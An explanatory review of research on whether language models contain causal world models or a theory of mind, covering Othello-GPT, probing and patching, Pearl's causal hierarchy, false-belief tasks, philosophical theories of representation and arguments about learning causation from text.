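# Whether language models hold a causal model of the world or of minds, and how to test it

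## Language models, causal models and theory of mind

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Language models can usually predict correctly what happens to a glass that slides off a table, or where a man will look for keys that his wife has moved. Researchers disagree about how they do this. The network might contain a causal model of the situation, a structure that represents which things cause which others and so still predicts correctly after someone changes one of them from outside. Or it might rely on shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers over a limited range of cases without representing what makes the answers right.

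### What a lookup table can do

Even perfect accuracy does not prove that a language model has a world model, an internal representation of the state of some domain. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has about 255,000 possible games, few enough for a programmer to list every position a player can meet and the best move in each. A program that only looked up positions in this list would never lose, but it would contain nothing about rows, columns or the aim of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same point in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* with a similar program, a table that turns any sequence of moves into the correct next board. The term "world model" describes how a system works inside, and they think it would be unhelpful to apply it to a table of stored answers.

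The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about conversation in 1981. He imagined a machine, now called a Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible exchange up to some length. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts that Block's machine was meant to mimic the talk of an aunt called Bertha. The review *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models, the default assumption until there is evidence against it.

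A language model cannot literally be a lookup table of conversations, because the table would be too large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table covering every 100-word conversation needs 10,000^100 = 10^400 entries, by the count in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), and the observable universe holds only about 10^80 atoms. But a network could still store many fragments and combine them. The natural test is to give it problems whose answers it could not have stored. *Representation in large language models* uses the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table has no entry for 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for combining them can still work out the answer.

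Shortcuts complicate that check because they also work on new cases. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training photographs, rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions, so the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy. Unlike a lookup table, it works on new photographs, as long as doctors keep photographing lesions in the same way. Placing a ruler beside a harmless mole exposes the shortcut, because the network's answer shifts towards "malignant" even though the mole hasn't changed.

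### How a language model works

The parts of a language model are easiest to see in a small model, and the small model that researchers have studied most plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, and such networks have since become a standard test case.

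A language model processes text as tokens, which in ordinary language are words or parts of words. The Othello network has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four in the centre are full from the start). The network converts each token into a list of 512 numbers and passes the lists through eight layers. In every layer, eight attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The numbers the network computes at each layer for a given input are its activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible next token. To produce a longer text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

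Training starts from random weights. At each point in a game, the network assigns a probability *p* to the move that actually came next, and the training procedure scores the error as −log *p*, which is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over the whole collection, which in the main version contained 20 million games of random legal moves. Li and colleagues gave the network neither the rules nor any picture of the board, so it had to learn even which squares are adjacent from the move sequences.

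Random play makes the exercise more informative because strategy cannot help predict the next move. If ten moves are legal, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 0.1. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network learns this even spread over the legal moves, with more than 99% accuracy on legality. Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs on the board, and the input never includes those colours.

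To test whether the network had simply stored the games, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a network on the rest. On sequences it could not have stored, its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. This rules out stored sequences as an explanation, but not shortcuts. Some of the boards in the test may also have been familiar, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Researchers have since found information about the board inside these networks, but disagree about what it amounts to. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) examine whether the same network's activations also distinguish between ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square or trapping nothing.

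Researchers in this area often use probes and patching to study what happens inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen fact from the model's activations, such as whether a given square holds a black disc. Patching means replacing some of the activations in one run with those from another and observing how the output changes. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls patching "interchange intervention" in its glossary and describes it as an improvement on ablation, which only disables a component.

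Commercial language models follow the same design on a vastly larger scale, with text from books and the web in place of game records. After the initial training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, partly to make it follow instructions. A growing share of recent gains comes from refinement at this later stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's article on the international scientific report of that name. Developers also train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models were still a recent development in January 2025, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer by contributors to the same series of reports. They matter when testing for a causal model because the written steps become part of the input to every later step, so a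 model can track a situation partly in the text it writes instead of wholly in its activations.

### A causal model worked through

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and people carry umbrellas on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. The causal model has two variables and one arrow, from rain to umbrella. Someone indoors sees a passer-by with an umbrella and wants to know how likely it is to be raining.

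P(umbrella) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(rain | umbrella) = (0.3 × 0.9) / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

Suppose a shop hands out umbrellas to everyone in the street. The chance of rain is still 0.3. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this branch of mathematics, writes this as P(rain | do(umbrella)) = 0.3, where "do" means that somebody set the variable from outside. In the causal model, setting the variable removes the arrow into "umbrella" and leaves everything else unchanged.

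This answer depends on the direction of the arrow, which the observations alone do not determine. In a rival model, umbrellas cause rain. People carry umbrellas on 34% of days for no particular reason, and rain follows with probability 0.79 on those days and about 0.05 on the others. This model reproduces every frequency in the original, so watching from the window for any number of days would not distinguish the two. Their predictions differ once the shop gives away umbrellas, because the rival model predicts that this will raise the chance of rain to 0.79.

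In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest, association, concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, as when someone indoors sees an umbrella outside and infers that it is raining. The second, intervention, concerns what happens if somebody acts. For example, a shop's owner can't predict the effect of doubling a price from past sales alone, because prices rose in the past for reasons that may also have affected sales. The highest level, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

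The umbrella example shows why counterfactuals need their own level. Suppose it rained today and Maria carried an umbrella. Would she have carried one if it had stayed dry? In one town, 10% of people always carry an umbrella, 80% carry one only in the rain, and 10% never do. In another, 90% carry one only in the rain and 10% only on dry days. In both towns, 90% of people carry umbrellas on wet days and 10% on dry days, so an experimenter who could switch the rain on and off would count the same totals. Yet in the first town, the probability that Maria always carries an umbrella, and so would have carried one today even if it had stayed dry, is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. In the second town, she certainly would not have. The answer depends on how the weather affects individual people, which can't be determined from the totals.

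### The same structure for a mind

A causal model of a person needs a few more variables. What the person sees depends on the state of the world, and what they believe depends on what they see and what they believed before. Their beliefs and desires together produce their actions.

```
world ───> what the person sees ──┐
                                  ├──> belief ──┐
           earlier belief ────────┘             ├──> action
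                                     desire ────┘
```

In a causal model of a mind, the world affects a person's actions only through the person's beliefs. If somebody moves a bar of chocolate while its owner is out of the room, the owner still believes it is in the old place and goes there to get it.

An observer can also run the model backwards, from what people do to what they must have thought and wanted. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, wrote this down as an application of Bayes' rule. For a single action *A* in a situation *S*, with desires *D*, a percept *P*, an earlier belief *B*₀ and an updated belief *B*₁ (*B* stands for the pair):

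Pr(*B*, *D*, *P*, *S* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) × Pr(*P* | *S*) × Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

The first three factors on the right correspond to arrows in the diagram: how belief and desire lead to action, how seeing changes belief, and how the situation determines what the person can see. The last factor represents what the observer assumes before anything happens.

In one scene used by Baker and colleagues, a student leaves the office to find lunch and can see a Korean food truck. The student walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected the Mexican truck behind the building, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The causal model produces the same inference. A rule such as "people want what they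 walk towards" could not, because the student never walked towards a Mexican truck. Baker and colleagues apply the same distinction between causal models and shortcuts to human psychology, contrasting their "model-based" account with "cue-based" ones that link visible movements directly to mental states.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether chimpanzees have this capacity. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to make predictions. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videos of a man struggling to reach bananas and then chose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in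 21 of 24 trials.

The chimpanzee may have worked out what the man wanted, but Premack and Woodruff saw that she might instead have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. They conceded that this first experiment could not decide between the two explanations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others raised a further difficulty at the time, which Bloom and German (2000) restate. An observer who knows that the chocolate is in the basket can predict that someone looking for food will search there, without considering what that person believes. When the person's belief is true, the facts alone give the right prediction, so a test of whether the observer understands beliefs has to use a false one.

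Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, built such a test for children. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody moves the object while the character is away. The children are then asked where the character will look on returning. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly could usually say where the object had first been.

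The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism* describes the best-known version, which uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket. In the diagram, moving the marble changes where it is but not what Sally sees, so she still believes it is in the basket. That belief, together with her wish for the marble, causes her to look there. Someone who predicted her action from the marble's actual location would say she will look in the box. Most children without autism answer this version correctly by the age of four, earlier than the original figures suggest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that several details of the task make it easier or harder, but that children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically before they start school.

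Language models have passed many tasks of this type and failed others. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states generate behaviour, and they doubt that tests made for children can detect one in a language model. The designers of those tests took care to rule out simple visible cues, but they had no reason to ask whether a child had already heard the story. The Sally and Anne story has appeared in textbooks and articles for decades, so a network trained on such texts could answer "basket" by completing a familiar sequence, as Sarah may have done with her photographs.

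## What would count as having a causal model

Saying that a language model has a causal model can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 note on world models, recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. The list below separates six claims, from weakest to strongest. Each of the first five comes with an example of a system that satisfies it but not the next.

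1. A probe can read information about the world off the activations. The bare list of moves determines what an Othello board looks like, so a network that only stored the list would meet this claim. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a probe that had learned the rules could then work out the board, although the network never had.
2. The network uses the information. Language models keep track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite experiments in which erasing this information made the models worse at choosing the matching verb. But one grammatical feature is not the state of a domain, meaning everything about it at one moment that matters for what can happen next.
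3. The system tracks the state of a domain. A camera above a noughts-and-crosses board could do this, with software that lists the marks and sounds a buzzer at three in a row. It has no means of working out what the board would look like after a cross in the centre.
4. The system represents how actions change the state. Imagine a table of how many people would carry umbrellas if an experimenter switched the rain on or off. It predicts the effect of the switch. It cannot settle whether Maria, who carried an umbrella in today's rain, would have carried one on a dry day, because the two towns described earlier would have identical tables.
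5. The system answers questions about interventions and counterfactuals correctly. A causal model of Maria's town that included each person's response to the weather could do this for umbrellas. It would contain nothing that applied to sunglasses.
6. The system gets its answers by applying one set of principles across settings, as a physicist uses the same laws of motion for a falling glass and for a planet.

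When researchers alter the Othello network's internal record of a square, its predicted moves change to fit the altered board. Millière and Buckner accept this as a world model in a minimal sense, but they know of no evidence that the network simulates sequences of future moves on its internal board to find a way to win. Doing so would not have helped it predict moves in the random games it was trained on.

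### A definition that experimenters can check

Li and colleagues start from a world *W*, which can be anything from a living room to a pair of numbers. An observation function α turns the state of the world into the input *X*, and the network turns *X* into an output *Y*. They split the network in two at some layer. The first part, *f*₁, computes the activations *Z* from *X*, and the second part, *f*₂, computes *Y* from *Z*. A world model *M* is a simplified description of the world that can be derived in two ways.

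```
input X ────f₁───> activations Z ────f₂───> output Y
   ^                     │
   │ α                   │ g
   │                     v
world W ────φ────> world model M
```

For every state *w* of the world, the routes have to agree:

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

The function φ describes the world directly, and *g* computes the same description from the network's activations. Both must be simple. Otherwise anyone could choose an arbitrary *g*, define φ as whatever *g* outputs, and claim that any network has a world model. In practice *g* is usually linear (a weighted sum of activations) or reads the value of a single neuron. Simplicity is harder to define for φ when *W* is the real world, and the paper suggests using functions that a person can understand or a human labeller can apply.

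Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted whether a review was favourable as accurately as the best methods of the time. Here *W* contains the reviewers and their feelings, α is the process of writing and collecting reviews, *X* is the text and *Y* is the next character. The world model *M* is the writer's sentiment. Human labellers supply φ by judging the review, and *g* simply reads the neuron's activation.

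Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no comparably simple function could compute it directly from the input. This condition is strict, because a table of how often words occur near one another already contains a rough linear model of facts about society and geography, including which capital belongs to which country. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' activations. Li and colleagues reply that more work is needed to show that the networks learned this geography, since it may already have been in the word counts.

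The same problem arises outside language. Suppose *n* numbers describe the state of a smoothly changing system and an observer records only one quantity over time. Floris Takens proved that 2*n* + 1 successive readings are generally enough to reconstruct the whole state, up to a smooth distortion. A network that seems to have recovered the hidden variables may therefore have done little more than collect successive readings. One check is to replace *f*₁ with a random function and see whether a simple probe can still recover the model.

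A world model is "emergent" if no simple function could read it off the output either. Radford's network, for example, represented sentiment even though it was trained only to predict characters. Finding sentiment in a network trained to rate it would be unsurprising. "Nontrivial" refers to the restriction to simple functions together with these extra conditions, and has no separate formula.

Neither condition guarantees that the network makes any use of *M*. The activations might consist of two blocks, with the world model in one of them and *f*₂ reading only the other. A world model is "causal" in the complete sense if it determines the whole output, so that some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂(*g*(*z*)) = *f*₂(*z*) for all activations *z*. Small networks that add numbers on a clock face may meet this standard, but Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete world model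 inside ChatGPT. Their weaker version concerns one aspect of the output, which a function *h* picks out:

φ₂(*g*(*z*)) = *h*(*f*₂(*z*))

Radford's team tested the sentiment neuron's effect by fixing its value while the network wrote. Human labellers judged the continuations negative when the neuron was set to zero and positive when it was set to one. The neuron thus controls the tone of the text without determining each character. A later study questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction, though Li and colleagues consider that study's results unclear.

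They also allow for "local" world models, which hold only for some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose systems have only this kind. They accept a good approximation, since real networks rarely satisfy such equations exactly. An approximate match is evidence that a world model explains part of the behaviour, but shortcuts may explain the rest.

In this vocabulary, a "causal" representation is one that affects the network's output, not one that is about causes. The sentiment neuron passes the causal test even though it represents a single variable, with no causal links to other variables. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could satisfy every part of their definition and get no further than the third claim on the list.

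An extension would have to add a rule to the model for each action in the world. In noughts and crosses, placing a cross in the centre and then describing the board should give the same result as describing the board first and then adding a cross to the description. If φ(*w*) is the model's description of a world state *w*, *T* is a change in the world and *t* is the corresponding change in the model, then φ(*T*(*w*)) must equal *t*(φ(*w*)). The network itself would have to compute *t*. A causal model must also have a *t* for changes that no player makes, such as rubbing out a cross.

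### What makes an internal state about the world

Activations can match the world because they match something else that resembles it. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues took the activations for colour words in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and compared them with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. They found a modest but statistically significant correspondence. The models might represent colours, or they might represent how people use colour words, which itself follows the similarities between colours.

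Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines this problem using the structural account of representation, on which the relations among internal states mirror relations in the domain they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Williams also requires that the system exploit this correspondence. Later processing has to respond to the internal relations, and success at the task has to depend on how closely they match the domain. This second requirement is needed because mirroring alone is too easy to find. Neurons differ slightly in colour, for example, and somebody could pair them with nearby objects so that the shades matched some relation among the objects. The shades would still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

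Whether a model succeeds depends on its task. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. According to Williams, the task is prediction for models that have had only their initial training, and truthful answering for models fine-tuned on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness.

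A supporter of the structural account would accept an experiment that compares how much a model's performance depends on its activations matching the world and how much on their matching the statistics of words. The experimenter shifts the activations at one layer closer to the true pairing of countries and capitals, then separately closer to the word statistics, and compares the effects on performance. This can work only where the two differ, as they probably do for Australia, whose name may well appear more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Chen and colleagues did half of such an experiment in 2023 on the small models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Pushing the activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. They did not test word statistics, so the result shows that the models use something correlated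 with geography, which may or may not be geography itself.

The causal-informational account bases representation on dependence instead of resemblance. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more probable when there is smoke. On the simplest version, a model represents a fact if a probe can read it accurately from the model's activations on new inputs. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text-only models, which seem to lack the necessary contact with the world, are connected to it through writing, because cats cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the activations. They add that an object need not directly cause its representation. A barometer indicates a coming storm because falling pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Williams sees a difficulty for any connection through words, since people constantly write about things that are absent, past or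 fictional.

A purely informational account also has trouble explaining error. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees, the account implies that the state means "fly or bee", so the frog can never be wrong. Teleosemantic accounts solve this by basing a state's meaning on its function. The frog's ancestors survived because the small dark things they snapped at were usually flies, so the state's function is to indicate flies, and it is false when a bee triggers it. On these accounts, a language model's states get their functions from training rather than evolution.

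A teleosemanticist needs to know what training rewarded, because no experiment on the finished network can reveal what its states are for. Millière and Buckner propose a test for error that can be used once this is known. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a probe can check whether its activations encode the subject as plural. If they do, and shifting them to "singular" corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from a false internal representation. The same procedure would apply to a false representation of a glass or of somebody's belief.

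Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions set by these accounts. Their evidence for information and causal influence includes the Othello network. For structure, they cite tests in which GPT-3, a text-only model, was given a few examples of "north" or "east" in small grids of digits and then correctly applied the other compass directions. For selection, they argue that training keeps weight settings that reduce error, much as evolution keeps useful traits. They argue that this comparison holds even though mutations are random and training adjusts weights in a chosen direction.

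Goldstein and Levinstein take their remaining condition from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that representations must influence behaviour in the way that ordinary reasoning does. For evidence, they turn to an experiment by Musker and Pavlick (2023) on what makes something a mop. In a causal model of such tools, the maker's purpose and the user's goal affect the outcome only through the object's physical structure and what the user does with it. So once a story fully describes the structure, the maker's purpose should matter little. GPT-4 judged altered stories much as people did, and, as a causal model predicts, flaws in the object or its use changed its answers more than flaws in the purpose behind it. Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that GPT-4 builds such models, because they had only its answers to go on. Goldstein and Levinstein think findings about the internals of other networks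 make the causal reading more plausible, but those findings concern other tasks.

They also concede several failures, including GPT-4o's trouble with variants of a logic puzzle about what other people know. They defend a strong conclusion about representation but a much weaker one about minds, because they consider it open whether language models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires.

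### Do language models represent the world or what people say about it?

The most direct objection is to the selection condition. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) accepts the teleosemantic framework but argues that it gives a different answer. In its account, initial training rewards predicting words, so the resulting states represent which words occur together. Fine-tuning then shifts these states towards representing human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in ratings of answers. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) makes a related argument that teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms that had to find food and escape danger, whereas a language model's connection to the world comes from the people who rate it.

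Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the opposite view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that when developers fine-tune a model for factual accuracy, an answer's success depends on the facts, so training keeps internal states because they carry information about the world. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone can be enough in a closed domain such as a board game, where the way to predict the next move is to track the board.

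The two sides disagree about cases where raters are wrong. If raters reward a popular error, training keeps internal states that match the raters' opinions rather than the facts, so the objection looks correct here. The objection is weaker when the reward doesn't depend on opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models for robots, whose training selects internal states partly because they help the robot act successfully. Another example is a program that rewards a model for writing code that runs.

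Whether language models represent the world or only people's beliefs about it matters less to the question of causal models than it might seem. A network that represented only people's beliefs about glasses and tables could still predict what happens when somebody pushes a glass, because those beliefs are mostly true and include beliefs about causes. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent about the world, and even understand, without having states directed at the world. Whether texts contain enough information to teach causal relations is a separate question.

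### Tacit knowledge

A tester may care less about what an internal state refers to than about whether a single structure inside the model produces many of its answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes a suitable concept, tacit knowledge, from the philosopher Martin Davies, who described it in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't written down in it but corresponds to an internal structure that causes its behaviour. This falls between having a rule explicitly, for example as a line in a traditional program's database, and merely behaving in a way that conforms to the rule. A network that sorts cats from dogs correctly conforms to a rule about ears and equally to a rule about pupils, so its answers don't show which of them guides it.

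Davies set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs with related meanings must share some property that the system can respond to. Most importantly, a single component, which he calls a causal common factor, must produce all the answers that belong together. Budding illustrates this with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. In one version, a single component links every sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris". In another, the network has memorised the answer to each sentence separately. The two versions behave identically until somebody intervenes. Changing the common factor changes the answer to every sentence about the tower and no others, whereas changing one memorised answer affects only that sentence.

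Davies himself denied that networks of this kind could have tacit knowledge, because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. Their representations of "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee" would share no identical property. Budding replies that they don't need one, because language models represent similar inputs with similar activations, which can lead to the same processing.

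The evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited facts inside GPT-J, an early language model, in 2022. If a common factor underlies the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower, an edit that moves the tower to Rome should also produce "Rome" for reworded questions, without moving other landmarks. The edits largely had this effect. A replication by Hase and colleagues weakens the case, because edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether more recent models behave the same way.

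An internal structure that produces all of a language model's answers about a tower's location is evidence only that it has knowledge of a fact. For it to have a causal model, a single structure would have to produce its answers about glasses, cups and plates that lose their support, and altering that structure would have to change all those answers together. Causal abstraction, a mathematical method for matching parts of a network to the variables of a proposed causal model, makes this kind of test precise.

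### A theory and the models it generates

Even a perfect causal model of one situation may be useless in the next. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, compare such a model to a diagram of one circuit. They compare a theory for building models to the theory of electromagnetism, which allows an engineer to draw a diagram for any circuit. The causal model of the student looking for a food truck has a fixed set of variables for one person, so it has no place for a friend who is looking for the student and has to guess where the student will go.

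Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind resembles a programming language in which one can write such models. Their example, memo, has special statements for what an agent thinks, knows, wants and chooses. Suppose Ali picks a bar after work and prefers good bars close to the office. The probability that he picks a given bar is proportional to exp(quality − distance). If a near bar has quality 2 and distance 1, and a far one has quality 4 and distance 2, then

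P(Ali picks the far bar) = *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 0.73

Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know where he is. If meeting him is worth 10 to her and anything else is worth 0, the expected value of going to the far bar is about 7.3, and that of going to the near one is about 2.7. She goes to the far bar with probability 0.99 under the same exponential rule, and the two meet about 73% of the time.

If a small mistake in the program makes Zoe's choice depend on where Ali really is, rather than where she expects him to be, the calculated chance of a meeting rises above 99.99%, as though she could read his mind. Memo rejects the faulty program, while WebPPL, a more general language for probability models, runs it without an error. Chandra and colleagues say the theory lies in such restrictions. Memo can express endlessly many social situations, but not those in which people act on facts they have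 no access to.

A language model could therefore answer correctly about Sally's marble with a model of only that one kind of story. Evidence for a theory has to come from situations with a different structure, with more people or with beliefs about beliefs. This is partly why Muchovej, Royka and colleagues look for coherence, abstractness and consistency in a language model's answers about minds.

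A theory can also be wrong. Chandra and colleagues describe a reduced version of memo for a hypothetical three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs. The child would apply a single theory to every story, predict that people search where the object really is, and so get every false-belief story wrong. A language model with a theory like that would score as badly as one that had memorised the wrong answer to each story. But correcting the first model's theory would change all its answers together, including those to stories it had never seen.

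## Whether learning from text can give causal knowledge

Testing a language model for a causal model makes sense only if it could have acquired one. The philosopher Justin Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that it could not. The argument runs as follows:

1. No system can learn what causes what from observations alone unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
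2. Language models learn from observations alone and start with no causal assumptions.
3. So language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.
4. Theory of mind is a theory about causes, with clauses such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
5. Nobody can grasp a theory about causes without understanding causation.
6. So language models have no theory of mind.

Tiehen then concludes that language models cannot make assertions or requests, because these require intentions about what other people believe. None of the six steps depends on anything special about minds, and Tiehen accepts that the same reasoning would show that language models cannot understand how physical objects behave.

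### What observations leave open

Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that a day was 71% more likely to be rainy if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think droughts explain the pattern, because a long dry spell in that region makes people pray and also tends to end in rain. As with the umbrellas, the records also fit the opposite explanation, that the prayers brought rain, but the two explanations predict different results from an intervention, such as having a church pray on dates picked at random.

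Tiehen takes the general principle from Pearl, and the mathematics behind it is sound. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that even complete knowledge of which things occur together almost never determines what an intervention would do. The theorem is about data, so it applies to people as much as to networks. People overcome this limit by experimenting and by starting with assumptions about what can cause what. The weakest point of Tiehen's argument is the claim, also taken from Pearl, that language models have neither experiments nor such assumptions to draw on, which Tiehen acknowledges some researchers reject.

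### Text as a record of experiments

The figures from Murcia cover only prayers and rain, but language models are also trained on reports of clinical trials, failed recipes and code changes that fixed bugs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental data when somebody reads about them instead of running the experiment. Although a language model only observes text, some of that text describes what happened when somebody intervened.

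They also tested whether a network can learn to investigate causes without acting during its training. Their simplest game has five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them each time it is played. The player first gets five moves to set variables to chosen values and see what changes. A cue then identifies one variable, and the player scores more the higher it raises that variable. The researchers recorded an expert program playing the game and trained a network to imitate the recordings. D never affected E in the recorded games, even indirectly.

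In the test games, D was the strongest influence on E. The network discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than four simpler rules did, including one that repeated the earlier move that had given the highest value and two that relied on correlations. The network did much worse when it could only watch the variables during the test, not set them. Training on recordings had therefore given it a method for discovering causes, which it still had to apply in each new game. This is consistent with Bareinboim's theorem, but it contradicts the idea that passive training can teach nothing useful about causation.

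Another of their experiments bears more directly on text. Networks learned from games in which the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so they could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict written explanations that mentioned shape. When different objects later stood out in each feature, these networks chose by shape, while networks trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations gave the networks information that was missing from their observations. Ordinary text is full of such explanations, though many are wrong.

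Lampinen and colleagues gave a written version of a similar game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. In each game, a hidden rule made colour, shape or texture decide which object won. The prompt contained four example games, in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla then had to experiment in a new game to find that the third feature decided the winner. It succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on games with the two familiar features. This is a narrow result from one early model and a game with three possible answers, and all the causal structures in the study were small and free of loops.

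During training, many language models also learn from the consequences of their own outputs, such as ratings from people. This further weakens the claim that they learn only from observations.

### The causal parrot objection

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, agree that text contains causal facts but think language models recite them much as a parrot recites words. They suggest that someone who works out that altitude lowers temperature by comparing measurements from cities and mountains understands this, whereas someone who simply reads it on Wikipedia does not.

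Their formal version uses a real correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates per person, presumably because wealth leads to both. In a simplified model, half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if one coin lands heads and has many laureates if another does, while a poor country has neither. If a country eats a lot of chocolate, it must be rich, so its chance of having many laureates is that of the second coin. Forcing a country to eat chocolate does not make it rich:

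P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

Observing countries gives only the first figure. But if an encyclopedia states that wealth drives both chocolate consumption and the number of laureates, and that chocolate has no effect on laureates, a reader can answer the question about intervention with the overall share of countries that have many laureates, which is 1/4. Zečević and colleagues call a causal model "meta" if observations of it answer questions about interventions in another causal model. Here, the process that produces encyclopedia articles is meta to the process that produces laureates. They describe this as a loophole in Bareinboim's theorem.

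They conjecture that language models rely only on this loophole, so that whenever a model gets a causal question right, the answer was in its training data. They say this would be extremely difficult to check against the training data, so their experiments only measure how well models answer. One set of questions, such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", used chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and two other models of the time, Luminous and OPT, answered 50% and 20%. GPT-4 answered them all correctly, although the questions may have been in its training data. GPT-3 also answered them all correctly once its prompt included worked examples.

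A further set of 15 questions replaced some of the terms with invented words such as "Quab" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions that used only invented words. Its two errors came on questions that mentioned real phenomena such as melting poles, and it corrected both when the prompt included worked examples. According to Zečević and colleagues, its earlier mistakes came from bringing in information that the question had not supplied.

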